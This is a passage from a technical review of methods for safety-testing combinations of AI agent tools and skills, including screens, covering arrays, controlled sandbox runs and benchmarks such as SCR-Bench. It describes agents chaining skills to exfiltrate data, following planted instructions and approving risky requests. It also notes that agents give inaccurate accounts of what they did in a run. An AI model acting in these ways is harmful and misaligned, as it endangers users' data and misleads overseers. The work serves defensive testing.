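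Models did better when they judged a whole flagged combination than when they judged a single capability. Wang and colleagues had two models from different companies judge the 200 sampled hits. The models agreed on 159, and the human auditor accepted all 159 verdicts. However, the auditor could see both models' answers, which may have made it easier to agree with them.

Santra and colleagues combine code analysis with a language model. Code analysis establishes whatever can be determined from the code, and the language model fills in the rest but cannot override those findings. For example, code analysis can find that a program behaves differently depending on the user's role or language, but it takes some knowledge of the world to see that only the role is likely to control access.

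They compared the results with hand-made labels for 24 agents and scored them by F1, which combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that were found. Code analysis alone scored 0.934, language models alone 0.814 and the combination 0.983, where 1 is perfect. These scores aren't comparable with the kappa of 0.17, which measures how far two methods agree on skills that consist largely of prose. Fourteen of the 24 agents were copies in which the researchers had planted leaks.

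The method needs Python source code, so it can't analyze a tool that runs on someone else's server. Santra and colleagues mark anything they can't analyze as unknown instead of safe. An inventory should do the same and record where each label came from.

### When more evidence makes decisions worse

The remaining source of labels is what a tool does when it runs. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) examined how decisions about tools change as evidence builds up. They took eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones, which they made by hiding harmful behaviour in real open-source tools without changing the descriptions. They started with each tool's description, then added a record of its calls to the operating system, its effects in a mock environment, and finally its source code. At each stage, they used a set of logical rules to decide whether to reject the tool.

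| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 16 |
| + system calls | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 13 of 16 |
| + mock runs | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 14 of 16 |
| + source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 13 of 16 |

Descriptions alone were useless for identifying the malicious tools, because those tools had kept the originals' descriptions. System calls and mock runs helped. The source code then revealed one more malicious tool but also caused the rules to reject two harmless ones. One was a terminal controller, which lets an agent run commands on the user's machine. Its code showed that it could start programs, execute code and capture the screen, all of which a legitimate terminal controller might do.

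Ravindran and Deochake also tried a simple scoring program in place of the rules. With the source code added, it caught all eight malicious tools but rejected five of the eight harmless ones.

With the logical rules, correct decisions fell from 14 to 13, a difference of one tool, so the drop is a poor measure of how often extra evidence hurts. Someone who considers accepting one malicious tool worse than losing two useful ones would still prefer the last row. The terminal controller is more instructive than the totals. Source code shows what a tool could do, which is a poor guide to whether it is malicious. A decision method that treats powerful tools as malicious will reject a larger number of useful tools when given more information about them. Mock runs have the opposite weakness, because they show only the behaviour that the chosen inputs trigger.

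Rejection also wasn't the only cost. From the system-call stage onwards, the rules placed restrictions on every harmless tool they didn't reject.

### Roles depend on partners and tasks

A correct label for a tool may not hold for every use of it. Network access is fine when the user has asked for a weather forecast, but it may not be fine just after the agent has read sensitive files. Ravindran and Deochake describe a database query tool and a client for managing GitHub projects, each acceptable on its own. Their system blocks a workflow that reads database records and then updates a GitHub project, because the update could leak the records.

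The researchers tested 20 such scenarios, 12 with a single tool action and eight workflows with several steps. The full system judged all 20 correctly, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had designed the scenarios and the rules together. They learned more by removing the rules about combinations from the scoring program. Without those rules, the program still judged all 12 single-action scenarios correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight workflows, even though it had the same facts about every tool.

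Santra and colleagues include this dependence in the label. In their example of the news and preferences tools, the preferences tool's first label for leaking secrets is "no, unless the news tool writes a secret to shared memory". The analysis then finds that the news tool does this, so the label becomes "yes". Without the news tool, the label would have been "no", even though the preferences tool's code is the same. Similarly, a drug can be the precipitant in one pair and the object in another.

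The inventory should list what each component can do separately from the role it plays in a particular setup. For example, a tool's entry should list its ability to upload the contents of shared memory. Whether the tool leaks secrets depends on the other components and the task, so the tester has to work that out again for each combination.

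## Screening combinations and choosing which to run

Once the inventory is done, a tester can start the static screen. The screen takes almost no time, but many of the combinations it flags look harmless on inspection, and even a small agent has more combinations than anyone wants to run. The tester therefore has to choose which sets of components to run and which tasks to give them.

### The capability-union screen

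The screen takes the union of the components' capabilities, which means every capability that at least one of them has, and checks whether the union contains a forbidden combination. Wang and colleagues set it out for the moment when a user adds a skill to an agent:

1. List every capability of the skills already in the agent.
2. Add the capabilities of the new skill.
3. Find the forbidden combinations that the longer list contains and the shorter one doesn't.
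4. Block the installation if any of them has a critical rating, warn the user if they are all less severe, and allow it if there are none.
5. For each skill already in the agent, report any forbidden combination that it forms with the new skill, along with the evidence.

The evidence for each capability is the file name, the text pattern that matched, and the 40 characters on either side of the match, so a reviewer can see whether a skill sends data or only mentions doing so.

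Suppose an agent has one skill that writes files and another that starts programs. Together they form what Wang and colleagues call a persistent backdoor, which is rated high but not critical, so the user got a warning and continued. If the user now adds a skill that sends data over a network, the three skills form a dropper, which is critical, and step 4 blocks the installation. Step 5 reports nothing, because the new skill doesn't form a forbidden combination with either of the others alone. A more useful report would name the smallest group of skills that completes the combination.

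Step 3 checks only what the new skill adds. If an agent already has a skill that both reads files and sends data, the user can add more file readers without a warning. That is reasonable at installation, since another file reader adds no new type of action. Before release, however, a tester should compare the agent's full list of capabilities with every forbidden combination.

Checking pairs is enough to find every set that breaks one of these ten rules, because each three-capability combination on the list contains a two-capability combination that is also on it. For some other rules, checking pairs isn't enough. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three tools restricted to certain zones of a company's network. The first may run in zones A and B, the second in B and C, and the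 third in A and C. Any two of the tools share a zone, but no zone is common to all three, so every pair passes and the set of three fails.

For this reason, their screen always checks the whole set. Each tool has a written policy on how sensitive its data may be, whether the data must stay inside the organization, and where the tool may run. The screen applies the strictest value of each setting across the set, so adding a tool can never loosen the result. In the default mode, a tool meant for public data can't join a session that handles confidential data. With 16 policies that the researchers wrote for 32 tools, this mode blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples. A looser mode without this rule blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These figures come from one set of policies and don't measure real danger, but they suggest that a strict screen would allow very few larger sets.

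### What the screen found in a public registry

Wang and colleagues applied their screen, SkillReact, to ClawHub, a public registry of skills. They tried to download all 5,128 entries their crawler found and got 1,520. When they later retried 286 of the failures, 269 were available, so faulty download software explains at least some of the loss.

Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched a forbidden combination on their own and 651 passed. Those 651 skills form 651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs, and the screen flagged 47,075 of them, or 22.25%. In nearly three quarters of the flagged pairs, one skill contributed file reading and the other contributed network sending, both common labels in the registry. A web address in a skill's code is enough for the skill to receive the network-sending label. Without that label, the share of flagged pairs would fall below 2%.

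A pair can match several forbidden combinations, so the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 matches. Wang and colleagues drew 20 matches at random for each of the ten combinations and had a person review all 200. The reviewer upheld a match only if both skills really had the capabilities and the harm was plausible. The reviewer marked a match as a false positive if a skill's text only mentioned a capability, and as benign in context if the capabilities were real but no plausible workflow led to the harm.

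The reviewer upheld 39 of the 200 hits, or 19.5%. That figure gives equal weight to all ten combinations, although some are far more common than others. Weighting each by its share of all hits gives 18.2%:

| Forbidden combination | Share of all hits | Upheld | Contribution to the weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 42.7% | 2 of 20 | 4.3 points |
| Environment exfiltration | 22.6% | 5 of 20 | 5.6 points |
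| Credential theft | 17.2% | 5 of 20 | 4.3 points |
| Lethal trifecta | 8.9% | 5 of 20 | 2.2 points |
| The other six | 8.7% | 22 of 120 | 1.8 points |

### Why 22.25%, 6.78% and 4.05% measure different things

The screen flagged 22.25% of pairs, but the 18.2% is a share of hits, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Estimating how many pairs are risky requires knowing how the genuine hits are spread over the pairs, which the review didn't establish.

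Suppose a screen of 100 pairs flags 20 of them, with 35 hits in total, and a reviewer upholds a fifth of the hits, which is seven. The share of pairs that are risky depends on how those seven hits are distributed. If each belongs to a different pair, 7% of all pairs are risky. If a fifth of the flagged pairs are risky, matching the fraction of hits upheld, the share is 4%. If two pairs have three genuine hits each and a third pair has one, the share is 3%.

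At a rate of 18.2%, about 14,356 of the registry's 78,878 hits are genuine. If each belonged to a different pair, about 6.8% of the 211,575 pairs would be risky (Wang and colleagues give 6.78%). If the 18.2% is right, the share of risky pairs can't be higher than this, because each risky pair must have at least one genuine hit. The 4.05% comes from multiplying 22.25% by 18.2%, which assumes that either all the hits on a pair are genuine or none are.

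The true share could be below 4.05%. Any pair that matches the lethal trifecta also matches data exfiltration and credential theft, so genuine hits may well be concentrated in a few pairs. The 6.78% ceiling is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 18.2% runs from 11.3% to 27.4%, which would put the ceiling between about 4% and 10%.

Someone planning a review should use the 22.25% figure, because a person would have to look at all those pairs. The two lower figures are better estimates of how many pairs pose a plausible risk. None of the three measures how often an agent would do harm.

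### How far to trust the review

Twenty cases per combination is a small sample, particularly for data exfiltration. Two of its 20 hits were upheld, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 1% to 32%. One more upheld hit there would have raised the overall rate by two percentage points. The reviewer also checked 20 cases of reverse shells, which account for only 56 of the 78,878 hits. Equal samples are sensible for comparing the ten combinations, but a tester who mainly wants the overall rate should review more cases of the common ones.

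The reviewer could also see the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and never overruled the two models when they agreed, including on the 143 hits they both rejected. The models may have been right, but if a reviewer who hadn't seen their verdicts had accepted just one in ten of those hits, the number upheld would have risen from 39 to 53. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend adding a second reviewer and a round in which the reviewer decides before seeing the models' verdicts.

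Comparing where the models disagree can help testers shorten a list of hits. Claude accepted 19 of the 39 hits that the reviewer upheld, and GPT-5.5 accepted 36. A tester who relied on Claude alone would have dropped about half of the upheld hits. At least one model accepted 57 of the 200 hits, including all 39 that the reviewer upheld. Keeping every hit that either model accepted would therefore have cut the list by more than two thirds without losing any upheld hits, although that result also depends on a reviewer who had seen the models' verdicts.

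No one reviewed the 164,500 pairs that the screen passed, so the review measures the screen's false alarms but not the dangerous pairs it missed. The review also counts every pair equally, regardless of how many people install the two skills together.

### Ten components make 1,024 sets

Suppose a developer offers an agent with ten optional components. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of components, including the empty one, 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120 triples. If the components were picked at random from the 651 skills above, the screen would flag about ten of the 45 pairs on average, and a review like Wang and colleagues' would uphold perhaps two or three of those.

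The number of runs grows much faster than the number of sets suggests, because an agent's choices vary and each set needs many runs. With 20 tasks and ten runs of each, every set costs 200 runs:

| Sets to run | Number of sets | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| All sets | 1,024 | 204,800 |
| Sets of up to three components | 176 | 35,200 |
| Sets of up to two components | 56 | 11,200 |
| Covering array for triples | 12 | 2,400 |
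| Covering array for pairs | 6 | 1,200 |

Twenty optional components can form more than a million combinations. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Agent Safety Testing* treats complete testing as infeasible for agents with many tools and advises testers to prioritize by risk.

The last two rows of the table use covering arrays. NIST (2016), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a covering array as a matrix that includes every combination of values for some chosen number of factors. Here each factor is a component and its two values are present and absent. An array for pairs has to include, for any two components, a set with both, a set with neither, and a set with each one but not the other. Six sets are enough for ten components, A to J:

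| Set | Components present |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Each component appears in three of the five non-empty sets, and no two components appear in the same three. Any two components appear together at least once, because three sets plus three sets is more than five. Each also appears at least once without the other, because their three sets are not identical. The empty set covers the case where neither is present. There are only ten ways to choose three sets from five, so an eleventh component would need a seventh set.

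Covering every triple takes at least 12 sets. The sets that include A must by themselves cover every pair of the other nine components, which takes six sets. The sets without A must do the same, which takes another six. The 12-run Plackett–Burman design, a standard layout from the design of experiments, reaches this minimum.

The savings grow with the number of factors. In a trade report on NIST's software for building these arrays, AFCEA gives an example with 17 billion possible tests, about as many as 34 on/off switches would produce. Covering all three-way combinations took 33 tests, and covering all six-way combinations took 522.

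For agents, a covering array can find problems but not measure them. If set 2 leads to harm, the cause might be any of its 15 pairs or a single component. None of the six sets tests a component alone, so the tester needs further runs to tell an interaction from a faulty component. The array can also miss a harmful pair. For example, A and J appear together only in set 4, where one of the other four components might lead the agent to do the task in a way that avoids the harm.

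### How many factors a software fault needs

Covering arrays work well for ordinary software because most faults there depend on only a few conditions. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. Neither condition alone caused a failure. Such a fault is typically in code that runs only when both conditions hold, so a set of tests that includes every pair of settings will find it.

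NIST has collected data of this kind from many fields. Under what it calls the interaction rule, one factor or a pair of factors causes most failures, and combinations of three or more cause progressively fewer. *Combinatorial Software Testing*, in LogiGear Magazine, describes 15 years of medical device recalls that Kuhn and a colleague examined, in which only one fault needed four particular values, one of which was that 31 days had passed. It also reports that in other studies, pairwise tests could find between 50% and 97% of faults, so a tester who stopped at pairs could miss as many as half.

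Across six studies, the largest number of factors involved in any failure ranged from four to six. NIST calls this evidence "certainly not conclusive", and in one of the studies researchers had planted the errors themselves. As of 2016, NIST still knew of no failure that involved more than six factors. *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems* (Kuhn, Simos and Kacker, 2019) therefore describes combinatorial testing as effectively exhaustive, which is true only if no fault needs more factors than the array covers. A fault that needs eight conditions would rarely cause a failure and would be hard to diagnose, so such faults may be more common than the records suggest.

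### Why the rule may not hold for language models

Components are only some of the factors in an agent's behaviour. A leak might require a file reader, an email tool, a task that involves both, a planted instruction and a host model that follows it. Only two of these five factors are optional components. An array that covers all pairs of components but uses one task and one host model could miss the leak.

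Ordinary faults are also more repeatable than agent failures. If the device fails whenever the altitude is 0 and the flow is low, one test with those settings will reveal the fault. An agent with a dangerous pair of tools may do harm in only one run out of 50. In *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*, Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016) expect combinatorial tests to find even bugs that are hard to reproduce because they depend on indirect factors, as long as those factors are present during the test. For an agent, they could include the wording of an earlier message or the order of the tool list, and nobody has a complete list of them.

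The rule is also doubtful because a language model reads its whole context before each decision, whereas code that checks two conditions ignores everything else. Any component that adds text to the context could change the decision slightly, so there's no obvious reason why only two or three components would matter.

There is little direct evidence on agents. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, studied agents that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools as they work. For each pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither, with each one alone and with both. They kept a pair only if the agent stayed safe and useful in the first three conditions, then looked for harm when both updates were present. For triples, they ran all eight combinations and required the agent to be safe in the seven that left out at least one update.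 The agents ran on Qwen3-32B, and no attacker was involved.

| Test environment | Pairs that failed | Triples that failed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Too few to test |

The 18 triples that failed contained only updates that had been safe individually and in pairs, so testing pairs would have missed all of these failures. In the banking environment, the failure rate for triples was not much lower than for pairs, whereas NIST's data would suggest a steep fall.

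However, the banking triples all combine the same memory update and the same tool with one of nine prompt updates, on 60 versions of one refund task, so the 15 failures may reflect only a few distinct interactions. Some of the pairs that passed might also have failed on another run, in which case the harm didn't require all three components. The study shows that three-way failures probably occur in agents, but not how common they are.

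### Working backwards from dangerous tools

A covering array treats all components alike. If the tools' source code is available, a tester can instead start with the tools that could do the most damage and work backwards. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, did this for 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools. Their method is a form of fuzzing, in which a program feeds a system many varied inputs to see which ones break it. It has four steps:

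1. Find every tool in which an input can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database. There were 199.
2. Trace back to the tools that could supply that input, either directly or through a shared file or database. A language model discards chains that make no sense as a task. This left 2,388 chains.
3. Write a prompt that leads the agent through the chain, compare what the agent did with the plan, and correct the prompt until it works five times in a row. This succeeded for 2,213 chains.
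4. Introduce a harmful input, vary its form if the host model refuses it, and check whether it takes effect at the dangerous operation.

The search found 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them (83%) needed several tools. It took 68 hours and used about 121 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Without the step that finds chains, the search found 63 flaws, the same as the number that needed only one tool.

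The 365 flaws aren't all separate defects, though. There are only 199 dangerous tools, so several flaws probably end at the same tool, and restricting that tool could fix them all. Wu and colleagues recommend this kind of fix, such as replacing a tool that runs any command with one that accepts only a fixed form of command. The first step of their search also examines tools one at a time. A reviewer who read each tool's code for dangerous operations could therefore have found many of the places that need fixing, even though running each tool alone would have missed most of the flaws.

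The result is also weak evidence of how often agents would take these paths in ordinary use. In a sample of 200 chains, agents completed the chain in only 27% of runs with the first version of the prompt, even though it described the chain step by step. After corrections, they completed it in 95%. The search shows what can happen once an agent takes a path, so a tester has to estimate separately how likely the agent is to take it.

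Who supplied the harmful input also matters. In 225 of the 365 cases, the user did. Those flaws are a serious threat to a company that runs an agent for the public, but less of one to a person whose agent runs on their own laptop. In the other 140, the input came from a web page, a file or another outside source, and those flaws are relevant to both.

The chains may be the most useful output for choosing what to run. Wu and colleagues checked the 200 sampled chains by hand and found every link correct in 183. The sampled chains averaged 3.7 links, or nearly five tools if each chain is a simple sequence. A tester who ran only pairs would not reproduce most of them from start to finish. The check doesn't measure how many dangerous chains the search missed.

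### Varying the task

The same set of tools can be safe in one task and harmful in another, so a tester also needs a varied set of tasks. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) keep the tools fixed and use a language model to generate tasks in two phases. In the first phase, the model lists sequences of tool calls that a user might want and ways each could go wrong, such as the agent picking the wrong search result, acting on outdated information, or failing to check that an action worked. In the second phase, the model turns each idea into specific cases with different users, such as a finance chief at a startup running payroll or a charity treasurer paying out grants. Some users tell the agent not to ask for confirmation. In the main experiment, 25 ideas with 20 cases each gave 500 cases per environment.

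In one of the resulting cases, the agent has to reply to an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. It replies to the right email but takes the link from another, possibly malicious email. A capability screen can't catch this mistake, because the agent needs the same tools to do the task correctly.

Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much existing safety benchmarks leave out. They had a model turn the unsafe cases in a benchmark into rules for the agent, and they kept a small set of rules that was enough to make the agent pass the benchmark. They then gave the agent those rules, ran the new cases and calculated:

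uncovered rate = new cases that are still unsafe / all new cases

With GPT-4o-mini as the host model, the rate ranged from 12.8% to 78.0% across 12 environments. The method found more uncovered cases than two simpler ways of generating tasks in 31 of 36 comparisons. This is good evidence that starting from sequences of tool calls works better than directly asking a model for dangerous scenarios.

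The rates for stronger models are less certain. With GPT-5, the uncovered rate was between 6.6% and 13.4% in the five environments tested, well below the figure of more than 20% in the paper's abstract. The language model that judged whether each case was safe has a reported accuracy of 91.5%, so its error rate of about 8.5% could account for a large part of GPT-5's rate.

Chen and colleagues also report that the uncovered rate rises as they generate more cases and then levels off. This plateau is not a good reason to stop testing, because the rate is a share of the cases generated. If it levels off at 40%, two in five new cases still get past the rules. The number of new kinds of failure in each batch would be a better signal of when to stop. When that number approaches zero, the generator has probably found nearly all the kinds of failure it can, although a different generator might find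 more.

### Why the full set isn't always the worst case

For the capability-union screen, the agent with all ten components is the worst case. It has every capability that any smaller set has, so if one check finds no forbidden combination in the full set, none of the 1,024 sets has one.

Adding a component can make an agent's behaviour safer. Suppose an agent has a general upload tool and a company file-sharing tool that refuses confidential documents. With both, the agent may use the file-sharing tool for every request to send a document. If a customer leaves that tool out, the agent uses the upload tool instead and leaks the document. A test of the full set would have missed this leak. In Wang and colleagues' control experiment, models complied with a harmful request most often when they had no skills at all, which also shows that the largest set need not be the most dangerous.

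The full set is still worth testing, since some customers will use it and some harms need many components. But a clean result doesn't show that smaller sets are safe, so the tester should also run the sets people are most likely to install. Registries often publish install counts, which can change the priorities considerably. Wang and colleagues looked at 62 skills that could form a dropper with one popular notes skill, and only five had 50 or more installs.

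For the ten components, a tester might begin with the three flagged pairs that survive review. Testing these takes at most ten sets: each pair together, each member alone, and the agent with no optional components. The tester can then run the full set and the five non-empty sets of the covering array to look for unsuspected interactions. The total is at most 16 sets and 3,200 runs, compared with 204,800 runs for every possible set. If the budget allows, the tester should next run triples that are likely to interact, such as those on a chain that ends at a dangerous tool.

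## Running combinations in a sandbox with controls

If an agent with two new tools leaks a file during a test, the cause may be the combination, one of the tools alone, or the host model regardless of the tools. To tell which, a tester runs the same task under four conditions: with neither tool, with only tool A, with only tool B, and with both.

These invented harm rates show why all four are needed:

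| Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 2% | 30% | A and B interact |
| 0% | 1% | 29% | 30% | B is faulty by itself |
| 30% | 29% | 31% | 30% | The task or the host model causes the harm |
| 60% | 31% | 29% | 30% | Adding either component makes the agent more cautious |

A tester who ran only the combined arm would see 30% every time.

Everything else has to stay the same across the arms, including the task wording, the starting files, the host model version, and the harness with its permissions. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the environment, because files or memories left over from one run could affect the next. Wang and colleagues didn't fully isolate their first runs from the user's general settings for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. They later repeated part of the experiment with an empty home folder and checked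 that no outside settings had loaded. The differences between models remained, but without the repeat nobody could have ruled out the settings as the cause.

Each case also needs several runs in every arm, and more if the tester needs to detect a smaller effect. It makes sense to alternate between the arms instead of finishing one before starting the next. Otherwise, if the company hosting the model changes it partway through, the change will look like an effect of the components.

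Arms that test one component alone can mislead when the task needs both. If the task is to email a summary of a file, an agent without an email tool can't leak anything by email, so its harm rate of zero is little evidence about the file reader. A better control replaces the missing tool with a harmless stand-in, such as an email tool that saves drafts but can't send them. The stand-in also keeps the context about the same length.

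### Scoring the outcome

An agent's own account of a run is poor evidence, because it may say it refused after making the harmful call, or say it complied when nothing happened. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, therefore write a small checking program for each case. The program first checks the final state of the test environment, such as the sent mail or the contents of a code repository. If the state is inconclusive, the program uses the log of tool calls, which is weaker evidence because a call can fail. It checks the agent's reply only when the reply itself is the harm, as when the agent reveals a password in the chat.

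All tool calls pass through a gateway that logs both what each service returned and what the agent received. The two can differ because the tester may alter a result to plant an instruction. The checking program runs before the sandbox shuts down, so it can query the mail server or the payment service directly.

This is a good order of evidence, but the rest of the procedure needs changes before a tester can use it to compare arms. A second AI agent plays the user and adapts its messages over as many as ten turns. If this agent reports that the attack failed, the checking program never runs and the attempt counts as a failure, so any harm the agent overlooked goes uncounted. Running the checker every time would fix this. Because the messages adapt to the conversation, they would also differ between arms. The tester can use adaptive conversations to search for harmful behaviour, then replay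 a fixed set of messages in all four arms.

Feng and colleagues also ran a harmless version of each case, but it isn't a control for harm. Attacks succeeded in 90.6% of runs when the second agent controlled only the user's messages, while the harmless versions succeeded in 70.5%. Feng and colleagues attribute the gap of 20 percentage points to the adaptive messages. However, a harmless run succeeds when the agent completes its task, while an attack succeeds when harm occurs, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure any effect. A proper control would check the harmless runs for the same harm.

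Task completion needs to be scored separately from safety. Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTS4D*, gave agents office tasks along with malicious content planted in a file, web page, skill or other source. Of 6,560 runs, 4,461 (68.0%) were unsafe, and the agent still completed the task in 97% of those. In 810 of these completed runs, the unsafe behaviour left no evidence in the final output, so a reviewer who checked only that output would have missed it.

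A run that wasn't judged unsafe doesn't necessarily count as evidence of safe behaviour. In 128 runs, missing records or technical failures prevented a verdict, most often because the agent's files failed to export. In another 543, the agent did nothing unsafe, but there was no confirmation that it had encountered the planted content. An agent that never opened the malicious file hasn't shown that it would handle the file safely. Excluding these two groups raises the share of unsafe runs from 68.0% to 75.8%.

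A test report also has to define harm precisely. Zhou and colleagues count some attempts as unsafe even if the environment blocks them. Wang and colleagues count the tool calls a model issues, whether or not they work, and Xie and colleagues count only changes to the environment's state. The same run could count as harmful under the first two definitions but not the third, so rates from the three papers aren't comparable.

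### SCR-Bench

Xie and colleagues built SCR-Bench to compare isolated and combined skills for the three mechanisms they describe: capability flow, trust transfer and authorization confusion. They report only the overall risk of a path, *r*, which is the chance that the agent takes the path multiplied by the chance of harm once it has. A tester can measure the two factors separately by logging whether the agent called the second skill in each run. If it did so in 80 of 200 runs and 60 of those 80 ended in harm, the factors are 0.40 and 0.75, and *r* is 0.30.

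Small risks can add up across paths. If there are *N* paths with an average risk of *r*, the chance that at least one leads to harm is roughly:

R = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

Ten skills give 90 ordered pairs. If every pair were a usable path with a 1% risk, R would be about 60%. That figure is too high for most agents, since each task makes only some of the paths possible. The formula also treats the paths as independent, though Xie and colleagues don't claim that they are.

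Each of the 150 capability-flow cases pairs a discovery skill, which can only read, with a skill that can act. The cases cover access permissions, reporting, device control, network settings and scheduled jobs. A fifth arm, added to the usual four, gives explicit instructions to use both skills. The total is 33,750 runs, with five runs per case in each arm on each of nine host models.

A run counts as harmful only if the second skill acts on the same target that the first one found. The rate was zero for every model with no skills and with the discovery skill alone. The remaining arms gave these rates:

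| Host model | Acting skill alone | Both, ordinary task | Both, explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% | 92.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% | 41.9% |
| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% | 30.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 4.1% |
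| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Average | 1.4% | 33.6% | 35.9% |

The combined rates are the informative part of this table. The scoring rule makes the isolated rates low almost by definition, because an agent without the discovery skill can hardly act on a target which that skill found. A broader rule that counted any unauthorized change might have given the acting skill alone a higher rate.

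The 33.6% average doesn't describe any particular model, and it would change considerably with a different set of nine models. The two Claude models did no worse in the combined arm than with the acting skill alone, so their results show no sign of an interaction on an ordinary task.

The explicit instructions serve as a positive control, a condition that should produce the harm if the set-up works. They also help explain the low rates of harm on ordinary tasks. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 rarely completed the harmful path even when told which skills to use, so failing to find the path doesn't fully explain their low rates. DeepSeek-V4 did about as much harm on an ordinary task as when the path was spelled out. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview seems to have missed some paths that it would have followed if told to.

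**Trust transfer.** In a simulated skill market, five host models each decided 401 times whether to install a harmful skill, first without a review and then after a security-review skill had endorsed it. Without the endorsement, Gemini installed the skill in 5.5% of trials and the other four models never did. With the endorsement, Opus 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.7 installed it every time, Gemini in 97.8% of trials, GPT-5.4 in 96.5% and Opus 4.6 in 25.2%.

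These effects are very large, but two arms aren't enough to fully explain them. A third arm, in which the review skill runs but gives no verdict, would show whether the effects come from the endorsement or just from the presence of a reviewer. It is also debatable whether the review skill is safe by itself. Xie and colleagues treat it as harmless because it doesn't install anything, yet it endorses a harmful skill. A tester who gave the reviewer some known malicious skills would have found this fault without running a combination.

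Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of the nine models for capability flow but tied for the highest of the five for trust transfer. So a single host model can't serve as the worst case for every kind of interaction, which weakens the case for using one very compliant model the way drug researchers use an index drug.

**Authorization confusion.** Here the agent decides whether to approve risky requests in areas such as finance, privacy and human resources. The main results cover 118 cases and ten host models. Only 52 cases met the stricter criteria for the condition with plain findings, so Xie and colleagues report those separately:

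| What the agent sees before deciding | Approved, 118 cases | Approved, 52 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 15.7% | 14.6% |
| A task description related to the decision | 27.0% | 35.1% |
| Plain findings from an advisory skill | Not reported | 18.4% |
| Stronger advice from that skill, but no approval | 34.0% | 39.6% |

The paper's headline result is the increase between the first two rows. Neither condition uses an advisory skill, so the increase comes from the task description, not from an interaction between skills. The related task description is a better baseline for judging the skill. Compared with that baseline, stronger advice raised approvals by about seven points in the 118 cases, while plain findings came with far fewer approvals in the 52 cases.

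Results again varied widely between the models behind the averages. Kimi-K2 approved 47.3% of risky requests after reading unrelated text and 88.4% after the stronger advice, while GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 9.5% to 7.3%. Removing the advisory skill won't fix a model that approves nearly half of all risky requests without any advice.

### Why the agent was most obedient with no skills

Wang and colleagues ran a control that seems to contradict SCR-Bench. They took an explicit request to download a program and run it, kept the wording fixed, and changed only the skills described in the prompt. Six models from companies other than Anthropic each answered three times per arm:

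| Skills in the prompt | Complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| A popular notes skill | 12 of 18 |
| A second skill | 11 of 18 |
| Both | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |

The suspect pair was no worse than an unrelated pair, and compliance was lower with every set of skills than with no skills. The unrelated pair is a useful extra arm because it shows that the drop doesn't depend on what the suspect skills can do. The drop may come from having more text in the prompt, but 18 answers per arm are too few to be confident about the cause.

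The two results are compatible because the experiments change different things. In the ordinary capability-flow tasks, the user doesn't ask for harm, and it occurs only if the agent passes one skill's output to the other, so adding the second skill makes the harm possible. In the control, the user asks for the harm directly, so it is already possible without the skills. The skills can only change whether the model refuses, and the models almost never refused without them.

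The outcome measure also differed. The six models had no tools in the control, so compliance means that a model went along with the request in its written reply, while SCR-Bench counts changes in a test environment.

The control therefore doesn't show that combinations are harmless, and SCR-Bench doesn't show that installing more skills makes a model more obedient. A tester can check both possibilities by running the four arms twice, once with an ordinary task and once with an explicit harmful request. If the agent obeys the harmful request with no components installed, removing components won't help, and the developer needs stricter permissions or a different host model.

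The same point applies to the most striking result in Wang and colleagues' paper. Haiku 4.5 made the download call in all 39 trials, but every trial included a suspect pair of skills. The control didn't include Haiku, so nobody knows whether the model would have made the call with no skills, and Wang and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. Until then, the 39 trials are evidence that Haiku tends to follow the request, but not that the pair causes it to.

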